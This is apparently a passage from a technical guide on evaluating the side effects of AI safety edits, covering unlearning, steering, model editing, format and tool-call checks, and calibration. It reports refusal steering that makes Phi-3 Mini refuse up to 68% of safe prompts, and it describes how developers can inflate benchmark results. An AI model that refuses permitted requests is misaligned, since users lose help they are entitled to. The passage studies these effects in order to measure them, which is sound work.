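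In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to make Mistral-7B forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The model's score in computer security, a subject close to the target, fell from 66% to 26%, while its MMLU average fell only from 59.6% to 55.4%.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, provide an example from steering. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to make its moral judgements more or less sensitive to context, such as vivid suffering or family ties, and tested it on ETHICS, a benchmark with five parts. These are the scores with the strongest push against emotional context:

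| Part of ETHICS | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 70.8 | 58.6 |
| Deontology | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Justice | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Virtue | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| Average | 65.5 | 62.8 |

The average score fell by 2.7 points, but the score for common-sense judgements fell by 12.2. The scores for deontology and justice were the same at all eleven strengths, close to the 50% that guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. Those two parts could not show damage, and including them made the average loss look smaller.

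Separate scores for each subject solve this problem, but only if each subject has enough questions. Yu and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000 MMLU questions, or about 35 per subject. That is enough to detect a collapse, but not a loss of ten points. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, about three comparisons will also look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so a developer should repeat any surprising result on new questions.

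### What steering costs

At low strength, steering usually lowers MMLU scores by a few points or less. Yu and colleagues steered 11 models along directions for moral concerns such as care and authority, setting the strength as a percentage of the activations' normal size. At up to 20%, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine lost less than one. At 40%, the worst loss was 5.2 points. Sauter and Schirmer found a similar drop, from 68.8% to 65.7% in the worst case.

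A small drop in benchmark scores may mean that the edit was weak. In these tests, Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 5.2 points before instruction training and none after it. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model's activations more redundant, and so harder to disturb. But they also found that steering changed the moral answers of instruction-trained Qwen models two to four times less than those of the base versions. The instruction-trained models may therefore seem more robust partly because steering had less effect on the behavior it targeted.

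Steering strong enough to make a model much safer can also greatly reduce its capabilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 24,576 features. From the features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, they picked the one that most reliably increased refusals and held it at a fixed high value while the model ran.

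| | Unsteered | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |

The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. Scores fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics. Steering a feature for Western philosophy lowered scores even more in some tests, so the damage wasn't specific to the refusal feature. A system prompt that told the model to consider safety left MMLU at 68.0% and GSM8K at 83.5%, but it raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts only to 69.5%.

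In this experiment, the drop in MMLU was more than large enough to signal the loss in mathematics. MMLU even fell proportionally more than GSM8K after correcting for guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K. With the feature held at 12, the model kept only a quarter of its above-chance MMLU score, but 43% of its GSM8K score.

Some of the drop in MMLU score may not reflect lost knowledge, however. The steered model chose option C much more often than the others, whatever the question. A developer who sees such a preference can ask each question several times with the options in a different order. If the model keeps choosing the same letter, the edit has damaged how it selects an option, but its knowledge may be intact.

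### What repeated model edits cost

The effects of model edits accumulate, so a benchmark result holds only for the number of edits the developer had made when she ran the test. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on eight tasks as the number of edits grew. The tasks included solving GSM8K problems, summarizing chat conversations, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A mix of tasks is useful partly because some tasks suit some models badly. GPT-2 XL is so small and old that it probably solves almost no GSM8K problems before any edits, so summarizing could reveal more of the harm that edits do to it.

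Damage may appear only after many edits. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), scores for models edited with ROME or MEMIT stayed fairly stable for up to about 50 edits and then declined. With the older method MEND, scores fell sharply after 10 to 20 edits. Larger models lost more than smaller ones after the same number of edits, so testing a small model may underestimate the damage to a large one.

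Better methods delay the decline. When the same researchers limited how much the edits could disturb the model, its scores after 100 MEMIT edits stayed close to the original's. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) corrected the implementation of ROME and eliminated the sudden collapses that single edits could cause, but benchmark scores still declined after many edits. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) links this slower decline to noise that each edit adds to the weight matrix along with the new fact. A developer who keeps editing a model therefore has to keep comparing its benchmark scores with the original model's.

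### Unlearning, and whether MMLU foretells other losses

Zhu and colleagues tested how the choice of forget set affects unlearning. Their results show how poorly one benchmark can predict another. They used RMU to remove hazardous cybersecurity from Llama3-8B, once with text from CTFTime, a website about hacking contests, and once with passages that a language model had picked out of large general collections:

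| Forget set | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8 | 75.3 | 51.1 |
| CTFTime | 58.8 | 1.8 | 53.5 |
| Passages from general collections | 36.8 | 75.6 | 51.1 |

With CTFTime as the forget set, the model lost almost all its ability to solve the math word problems in GSM8K but only five points on MMLU. With the other forget set, it lost 27 points on MMLU and nothing on GSM8K. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, didn't reveal either failure. Since the model and method were the same, the text in the forget sets must have caused the difference, but the scores don't show why.

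Like CTFTime, the cybersecurity texts that experts collected for *The WMDP Benchmark* ruined arithmetic when used as a forget set. When Zhu and colleagues applied circuit breaking to Mistral-7B with these texts, the model's GSM8K score fell from 50.2% to 3.7%, while its MMLU score fell by only four points.

No ability consistently fails first in these experiments. Mathematics failed before multiple-choice knowledge in Raj's steered models and in some unlearned ones. The two fell together when O'Brien and colleagues steered refusal, and in one unlearned model only the MMLU score fell. A large drop on MMLU is a good reason to reject an edit, or at least to find out what went wrong. A stable score is weak evidence that the model can still do mathematics, and there is no reason to expect it to be better evidence for code or long tasks, which also require the model to write a correct sequence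 of steps.

### Win rate against the original model

Singh and colleagues report MMLU mainly so that readers can compare their results with earlier work, and they advise against using it to judge whether an unlearned model is still useful. Their objection is that it rewards choosing the best of several options, which a model can do even when it can no longer write a fluent reply. They prefer to have the edited and original models answer the same everyday instructions, from a collection called AlpacaEval. A judge model then scores both replies from 1 to 10, and the edited model's win rate is

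win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The original model would score 0.5 against itself. Unlearning isn't supposed to improve a model, so the ideal result is close to 0.5.

The paper that introduced JensUn compares it with existing methods for unlearning a set of little-known historical facts, using Llama-3.2-3B. JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to stay close to the original model on the retain set. Its loss has a lower limit, unlike that of gradient ascent. The existing methods include GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation.

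| Method | Target facts still recalled | Retain questions right | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 50.4% | 57.7% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score, but SimNPO has a win rate of 0.10 and JensUn 0.48. RMU scores eight points lower than SimNPO on MMLU, yet its replies are much better. The low win rates came largely from models that repeated a single token, a fault that answer scoring can't detect. These results make a convincing case against relying on MMLU for an assistant that people will talk to.

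There is less reason to rely on win rate instead. In the experiment with ten famous people, JensUn had a win rate of 0.52, slightly better than the ideal. But the model's accuracy on retain questions, which asked for facts related to the target that it should have kept, fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. Everyday instructions rarely require such facts, so the judge had little chance to notice the loss.

Like accuracy, a win rate can hide changes that cancel out. An edited model scores 0.5 whether it ties on all 100 prompts or wins 50 and loses 50, so a developer should report wins, ties and losses separately. Small deviations from 0.5 mean little. With 800 prompts and no ties, the standard error is about 0.018, so 0.48 and 0.52 are both compatible with no change.

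An edit that does hardly anything will also score well. Rejection tuning, which trains a model to decline questions about the target, had a win rate of 0.48 in the experiment with famous people and left MMLU unchanged. After the edit, the model could still answer 74.8% of rephrased questions about the target, compared with 78.6% before.

It also matters that win rate comes from the developers of JensUn, the method that does best on it. On the retain questions in the table, RMU did better than JensUn. Win rate is a good test of whether a model can still hold a conversation, but a developer also needs tests of knowledge and mathematics.

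### Gaming a benchmark

Training on retain data that resembles the benchmark can make an edit look safer than it is. In their experiment with historical facts, Singh and colleagues trained and tested on retain questions from the same five topics, and JensUn lost 4 points. In their experiment with famous people, the retain data for training and testing were completely different, and JensUn lost 18 points. Of the other methods they ran in both experiments, those that did not destroy the model also lost more in the second. The model and the target changed as well, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Singh and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the mismatch in retain data. The smaller loss reflects performance on facts like those in the retain set, but users will ask about other facts too.

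Developers can also choose an edit's settings by the same score that they later report. The procedure of Zhu and colleagues shows how much this can distort. For RMU, they varied two weights in the training loss, the number of training steps and the random sample of forget text, which gives 72 combinations for each forget set. They tested the resulting models on the target, on GSM8K, on TriviaQA and on tinyMMLU, a small selection of MMLU questions. They then ranked the models by

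U = −½ · S_f + ½ · S_r

where S_f is the percentage change in the target score and S_r the average percentage change on the three general benchmarks. Finally, they ran the best three models on the full MMLU and reported the average of their scores.

Only the full MMLU result was new; the scores on GSM8K, TriviaQA and the target had already helped to select the models, so luck probably inflated them somewhat. A single GSM8K score of around 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If 72 models were equally good, their errors were independent and GSM8K alone decided the ranking, the top model would score about 3 points too high. The real effect should be smaller, because the models answered the same questions, the ranking used several benchmarks, and the researchers averaged three models.

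Luck of this size matters when results are close. Mistral-7B scored 48.2% on GSM8K when the forget set was the experts' cybersecurity texts, and 48.7% when it was a textbook written by a language model. That difference is too small to show which forget set does less damage. With CTFTime, however, the model's score fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, and selection can't explain a drop that large. Selection favoured models that had kept their abilities, so the typical model in that search may well have been worse.

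The ranking formula lets strong forgetting offset the complete loss of one ability, because GSM8K counts for only a third of S_r, and S_r for half of U. Adding more questions would not fix this. Raj's rule limits the loss on each benchmark separately, so it would have rejected these models if GSM8K had been among the benchmarks.

The full MMLU test guarded against lucky results on the small selection of questions, but it measured the same kind of knowledge in the same format. Mistral-7B scored 59.6% on it before unlearning with CTFTime and 59.7% after, even though it had lost nine tenths of its ability to solve word problems.

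## Checking instructions, output formats and tool calls

In many applications, a program reads the model's output. A travel company might ask a model for a destination and a date in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields between brackets. If a bracket were missing, a person could still read the answer, but the program would stop with an error. Small error rates also add up when a model works as an agent and makes many tool calls, which are written requests to run a search or a piece of code. If 99% of calls are well formed and errors are independent, 82% of tasks with 20 calls will contain no malformed call. If 97% of calls are well formed, that share falls to 54%.

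### Instructions that a program can verify

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or putting the whole answer in JSON. A short program checks each instruction, so the test needs no judge model.

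The strict score counts an instruction as followed only if the unedited reply passes the check. The loose score counts it as followed if any of eight versions of the reply passes. These are the unedited reply and the seven versions made by removing the asterisks that mark bold text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these.

Each score is calculated at the instruction level and the prompt level. If a prompt contains three instructions and the reply follows two, the reply scores two thirds at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions under strict scoring, but only 76.9% of its replies followed every instruction in the prompt. Loose scoring raised these figures to 85.4% and 79.3%.

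A developer whose software reads the output needs the strict score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply that passes the loose check but fails the strict one because it opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" before giving correct JSON. Most programs would fail on that reply too. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an overlong reply, because deleting a line may bring it under its word limit. Comparing the two scores is still useful, because if an edit lowers only the strict score, the model has probably begun to add greetings or markup, which is fairly easy to fix.

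The baseline score for following a formatting instruction is above zero. In four tests in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), unsteered models never saw the formatting instruction, but 7% to 12% of their replies still satisfied it.

### JSON schemas and tool calls

IFEval's JSON instruction requires only that the output be JSON, but most software needs particular fields. A schema lists these fields, the type of each value, and whether each field is required. To test an edited model, the developer writes prompts that each come with a schema and a known correct answer, then runs both the edited model and the original on them. She parses each untrimmed output as JSON, checks the result against the schema, and compares the values with the correct ones. She should also record how many outputs reached the token limit, because a limit that is too low cuts off closing brackets and makes a working model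 fail the test.

Tool calls need two more checks, since the model must choose a tool and decide whether to use one at all:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The call can be parsed | The last bracket is missing |
| The tool exists | The model calls "find_flight", but the tool is named "search_flights" |
| The arguments fit the schema | The date is "next Tuesday" instead of 2026-12-08 |
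| The tool and values are right | A well-formed search for flights to the wrong city |
| The call is needed | A web search for 7 × 8 |

The last check needs some prompts that the model can answer without tools and others that require them. An edited model that never calls a tool makes no malformed calls, so the developer has to report missing calls as well as faulty ones.

### Separating format loss from knowledge loss

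When a program can't find an answer in the model's output, most benchmarks count the question as wrong. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from two different faults:

accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose an edit has these effects:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Unreadable answers | 1% | 22% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 81% | 77% |

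If only the share of readable answers had changed, accuracy would have fallen to 0.78 × 0.81, or 63%. Formatting failures therefore account for about 17 points of the 20-point drop, and lost knowledge or reasoning accounts for about three.

This calculation assumes that the questions with unreadable answers were no harder than the others. Hard questions often need long solutions, which have more chances to go wrong, so the readable answers may come mostly from easy questions. The developer can test for this by checking the original model's score on the questions that the edited model answered readably. If the original model got 88% of them right, the edited model's 77% is a loss of 11 points rather than four.

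A developer should also read a sample of the unreadable answers. Some may contain the right answer in the wrong format, while others are refusals, unfinished solutions or gibberish. Only the first kind is purely a formatting failure. Showing the model the format before each question also helps separate lost formatting ability from lost knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put two examples of a concise answer before its questions about hazardous biology, so that a badly formatted reply would be less likely to be mistaken for forgotten knowledge. A developer can do the same with non-target questions, and if the examples restore accuracy, the model still had the knowledge.

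The right repair depends on whether the edit damaged the model's formatting or its knowledge. Adding examples to the prompt, retrying failed calls, or briefly training the model on correctly formatted answers can fix a format fault. So can constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break the schema. None of these methods restores lost knowledge, which requires replacing the edit with a weaker or better-targeted one. Constrained decoding can also hide the loss, because nearly every output will fit the schema even when its values are wrong.

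Published benchmark scores often can't be split in this way. Sprejer and colleagues, for example, did not report how many of their steered 8B model's answers they marked wrong for lacking the required tag. If the unsteered model always wrote the tag, a missing tag in 28% of the steered answers would explain the entire drop in accuracy from 64.1% to 46.3%. However, they found that missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text, so many of those answers probably had worse faults.

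Answer scoring hides format loss completely, because it always produces a readable answer. Fan and colleagues examined one such answer after unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO). The scores for A, B, C and D had all fallen to similarly low values, far below those of the junk tokens the model actually wrote. Measures of forgetting have the same weakness. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that results depended on whether researchers let the model write freely, compared the probabilities of the answer letters, or compared those of the full answer texts.

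### Steering a model's use of tools

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to stop models from making needless tool calls. Their aim was efficiency, but a developer might use the same edit to limit what an agent can do. They had the model put a heading above each step, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". From 60 worked examples, they computed the average difference between the activations at reasoning headings and at tool headings. They then added this difference to the activations only when the model was about to write a heading.

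The mathematics problems often needed no tool. The questions about time required current information, which the model had to look up:

| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calls per question | Time: accuracy | Time: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.3 → 11.8 | 3.90 → 0.56 | 49 → 39 | 1.67 → 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 → 48.3 | 1.93 → 0.35 | 56 → 45 | 2.05 → 1.50 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 46.0 → 43.5 | 2.35 → 0.52 | 59 → 47 | 1.19 → 1.20 |
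| Mistral-Small (24B) | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.55 → 0.13 | 62 → 49 | 1.73 → 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 → 63.2 | 3.53 → 0.82 | 63 → 49 | 2.08 → 1.90 |

On mathematics tasks, tool calls fell by more than three quarters, and four of the five models lost less than five points. On questions about time, every model lost at least ten points. On tasks that required the model to ask the user for missing details, Llama-3.1-8B's score for recovering those details fell from 54.8 to 16.3.

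The researchers conclude that tools were often unnecessary in mathematics but essential in the other two domains. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for Mistral-Nemo, which lost 12 points on questions about time while making as many calls as before. The researchers also tried the opposite edit, which removes the same direction from the activations and makes models call tools more often. It lowered accuracy on these questions by 9 to 15 points, about as much as the edit that discouraged calls. With the opposite edit, Llama-3.1-8B asked users more questions than it did unsteered, but it recovered slightly fewer of the missing details than it had with the first edit. Both edits may have led the models to call tools at the wrong moments or to write worse queries. Neither fault can be detected from the average number of calls, so a developer needs to record which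 questions led to a call and whether the call returned what the model needed.

A smaller experiment shows that a broken output format can be mistaken for a successful edit. Llama-3.1-8B solved mathematics problems while writing its steps as JSON instead of under headings. A steering vector built from examples with headings cut calls by 64% and barely changed accuracy, which was 32.5% compared with 33.0% without steering. A vector built from JSON examples cut calls by 73%, but accuracy fell to 1.0% because the output was often malformed. The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, so it doesn't establish how common such failures are. The unsteered model scored 50.8% when it used headings, so a developer should compare the original and edited models only in the same format.

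### Evidence on other edits

For unlearning, the clearest figures come from Qwen2.5-14B, which Fan and colleagues made to forget hazardous knowledge with two methods:

| Method | Target questions right | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 72% | 0% | 14% |
| RMU | 32% | 76% | 90% | 45% |

Unlearning had worked about equally well in both models, and their MMLU scores were close, but the NPO model could no longer write usable answers. Its IFEval score is not far above what models get without seeing the instructions, although the tests differ somewhat. Its score of zero on GSM8K also suggests unreadable output, since a model that gets 72% on MMLU should be able to solve at least a few word problems. In another experiment, an NPO-unlearned Llama model answered a question about viruses by repeating "@nate". The effect of RMU is harder to judge because the comparison includes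 no scores for the unedited Qwen model, so the RMU model's IFEval score of 45% could be a small loss or a large one.

Some unlearning benchmarks make it harder to choose a baseline. TOFU and MUSE, a similar benchmark built from news and books, first train the model on the material it will later have to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this training alone substantially lowered IFEval scores. Anyone who compares the unlearned model only with the developer's original release will wrongly attribute that drop to unlearning.

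Yang and colleagues ran IFEval on 23 steering methods, with strict prompt-level scoring. They did not use IFEval to choose each method's strength, so it can test whether their selection score carries over to format. IFEval is also one of the eleven side effects they average into a single figure, but neither that average nor their judge of instruction relevance can show how much of the damage was to format.

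There is little evidence on how pruning and model editing affect structured output. Orgad and colleagues found that sparse pruning mainly damaged instruction following. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the worst pruned model often ran into the token limit, which would usually leave JSON unfinished. Neither group checked outputs against a schema. After many fact edits, some code models wrote "def" over and over. They would fail any format test, but this doesn't show whether a single edit causes milder damage.

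Researchers have also rarely tested long outputs and conversations. *RapidUn* (2025), which checks an unlearning method with IFEval and other tests, limited inputs to 256 tokens and left richer conversational settings to future work. A model that passes tests with short, single questions may still omit a required field in its tenth reply, so developers of chat assistants and agents have to test for this themselves.

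### What format scores predict, and how to game them

When software reads a model's output, a low format score is a good predictor of failure, but a high score is a much weaker predictor of success. In the tool-use study, models that kept to their headings well enough to solve mathematics problems still lost ten points or more on questions about time. Format scores may be more useful for detecting damage to written reasoning, since IFEval and GSM8K scores both showed damage from NPO that MMLU scores did not, but two unlearned models are too few to establish a general link.

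A model can also follow every format rule without saying anything useful. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the length, so "I like ice" would pass. Similarly, an empty pair of braces is valid JSON, and a model that wrote "always" repeatedly would satisfy instructions to use only lowercase letters and no commas. An edit that badly damages a model's writing could therefore leave some of these scores unchanged or raise them.

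*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a partial remedy, a version of the test that gives a reply zero if it is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other rules it follows. *Steer Like the LLM* instead reports coherence and format accuracy separately, which shows which of the two fell. Neither approach detects a false answer that is fluent and well formatted, so some prompts need answers that the developer can mark as right or wrong.

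A model can also score well because of its retain set. If every retain example uses the same chat template, with one short question and one short answer, the retain loss penalises changes to the model's behaviour in that setting, and the model will probably do well on IFEval prompts in the same template. But the loss doesn't directly penalise changes to how the model handles a second turn, a long system prompt or the result of a tool call, because the retain set has no examples of these.

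The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the comparisons here changed the template alone. Ren and colleagues cite work in which unlearning did less harm when the retain set resembled the forget set in syntax, so the form of the examples seems to matter as well as their subject. But other factors must matter too. In Fan and colleagues' main experiments, RMU preserved written answers fairly well with a retain set of plain Wikipedia text. Two other methods used the same question-and-answer version of the forget set to train the model to decline questions about the target, but only one kept IFEval and GSM8K scores close to the original model's.

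A developer can check for the problem by giving the same format instruction in the first message, in the system prompt, in the fifth turn of a conversation and after a tool returns its result. If the edited model matches the original only in the setting the retain set used, its good score there reflects the training data.

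## Checking whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

An edit can leave all of a model's answers unchanged but alter its confidence in them. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Accuracy benchmarks can't detect a loss of calibration because they measure only whether answers are correct.

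Suppose a model gives the same answers to 1,000 questions before and after a safety edit. It gets 70% right both times, but its mean confidence rises from 72% to 90%:

| | Answers | Right | Original confidence | Edited confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 500 | 88% | 90% | 98% |
| Harder questions | 500 | 52% | 54% | 82% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 70% | 72% | 90% |

Suppose a company's help service sends the model's answer to the customer when the model's confidence is at least 80%, and otherwise passes the question to staff. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes a service of this kind. With the original model, staff handle the 500 harder questions, and customers receive 60 wrong answers. With the edited model, staff receive no questions, and customers receive 300 wrong answers. If an edit made the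 model underconfident instead, staff would spend time on questions that the model could have answered.

### Measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. In the example, ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.20 (half of 0.10 plus half of 0.30). No choice of bins could bring it below 0.20, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence. Without the absolute value, conf(b) − acc(b) gives a signed error that is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

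The choice of bins still affects the result. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. If a model is more than 90% confident in nearly all its answers, those answers fall into one bin, where overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduce this problem, but very small bins add noise. In a bin of ten answers with a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.1.

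The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and in the example it rises from 0.178 to 0.228. The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. In the example, AUROC is 0.71 both before and after the edit, because the edited model is still more confident on the easier questions.

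All these measures also depend on how the developer obtains the confidence, and one source is token probability. For written answers, Hasegawa and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the tokens, while Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) averages their logarithms. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 90% each has a confidence of 66% by the first method and 90% by the second. With the first method, an edit that makes answers longer can therefore lower the measured confidence even if the token probabilities don't change.

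A model can also state its confidence as a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion weights each answer trivia questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.49 for one and 0.57 for the other, so the stated confidence matched accuracy badly even before any edit. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct. A developer should test whichever kind of confidence her application uses, since an edit may change one and not the other.

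### Pruning and quantisation

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention components, one at a time, from five open models with 32 or 36 layers. Removing eight from Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy on school science questions only from 80.9% to 79.8%. As they removed more, calibration tended to worsen in the Mistral and Llama models, and it sometimes swung widely while accuracy hardly changed. The swings were largest on tasks with answers of one or two tokens, probably because a small disturbance to one token then changes the overall confidence. A developer who tests only one pruning strength on such a task could easily get an unrepresentative result.

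The Qwen models became better calibrated at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. ECE can therefore improve even when a model becomes less accurate.

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) examines older open models quantised to 4 bits with GPTQ. Calibration error generally rose, though it fell on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-7B's average confidence in its chosen answers barely changed (96.8% before, 96.5% after), but the probability it gave to the right answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%. Confidence shifted most on questions where the original model had been unsure, and answers to those questions also flip most easily.

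Compression may change the ranking of answers by confidence less than it changes the match between confidence and accuracy. Cacioli gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 across four subjects at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits, and the order of the subjects stayed the same. The test covered only one model and a mild form of compression. None of the experiments in this section involved a safety edit, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will.

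### Model editing and steering

Model editing tends to make models underconfident about the facts it inserts. Hasegawa and colleagues edited ten open models and then asked about each new fact in different words. After edits with ROME, Llama-3.2-3B gave the new answer 67% of the time, but its average confidence was only 52%. According to the researchers, this happens because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, so nothing raises its probability further to match its accuracy.

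Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts that the edits did not touch. He gave the model passages that agreed or conflicted with its original answers. Some of the conflicting passages reported a real change and others made a false claim. For each passage, he compared the log-probabilities of the original answer and the passage's answer, and used the size of the difference as the model's confidence in its choice.

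The gentlest editing method, which trained a small set of added weights, left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75% and raised ECE only from 0.296 to 0.299. But the edited model was much worse at choosing which passages to follow, and its confidence was a less reliable sign that it had chosen well. Anand measured this with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of decisions, the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. It rose by 0.107 after the edit, compared with 0.005 after random changes of the same size to the weights.

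The ECE figures probably come from the MMLU questions, so some of the contrast may reflect the difference between exam questions and conflicting documents. Even so, ECE on a standard benchmark was not a warning sign, while perplexity was, nearly tripling from 9.8 to 29.0. Perplexity was a weaker warning sign with MEMIT, rising only to 11.5 even though the error measure rose by 0.102.

The damage also appeared in a more realistic task, in which the model answered questions using three retrieved documents. The task was deliberately hard, since one document was correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the gentle method and to 45.4% with MEMIT. Across five versions of the model, accuracy was lower where the error measure had risen more. The measure was less reliable for individual facts. After MEMIT edits, the model's confidence in its choice of passage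 was barely better than chance at predicting which answers would be wrong.

Steering can improve calibration when that is its aim. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes a method that steers models towards correct answers, and it improved both accuracy and calibration in three models. Zhao and colleagues steered only the step in which a model states its confidence, after it has already answered. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B on the trivia questions:

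| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

When the edit strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, calibration improved but the Brier score got worse. Since the answers were already fixed, the stated confidence must have become less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Neither method is a safety edit, so these results can't show how steering against sycophancy or towards refusal affects a model's confidence. Standard evaluations may not measure this either. For example, none of the 15 metrics in SteerScope, a set of tests for steering, measures calibration.

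### Admitting ignorance or inventing an answer

After unlearning, the model should no longer give confident answers about the target. If a prompt asks about a removed fact, the model might output "I don't know" or an invented answer. Which of these counts as working depends on the standard used.

If the standard is a model that never saw the forget set, the edited model should respond to questions about the target as the original model responds to questions about things it never learned. A developer can estimate this by asking the original model about people and events she made up. If it answers "I don't know" to 70% of these questions and invents answers to the rest, a similar split in the edited model's answers about the target would be a success.

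That standard is too lenient if people will act on the answers. A confidently invented dose is dangerous even if a model that had never seen the forget set would also have invented it. For such uses, an admission of ignorance should count as a success and a confident invention as a failure. A low-confidence invention falls in between, because a system can still refer it to a person. The developer also has to ask non-target questions that the original model answered correctly, since a model that replies "No idea" to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

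Multiple-choice tests need an extra option that lets the model admit it doesn't know. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds "Unknown" to the usual four options and counts a fact as known only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence. For written answers, the developer should count admissions of ignorance separately. Training like JensUn's can make "No idea" a very probable reply, and a program that treated the reply's token probability as confidence would record a confident wrong answer.

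Suppressing an answer is different from not knowing it. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that, with every unlearning method tested, unlearned models gave the forgotten answers much lower probabilities than models that were never taught the facts. On a four-option question, a model without the knowledge should give each option about 25%. If an unlearned model gives one option 1% and the others 33% each, anyone who sees the probabilities can guess which answer it learned to avoid.

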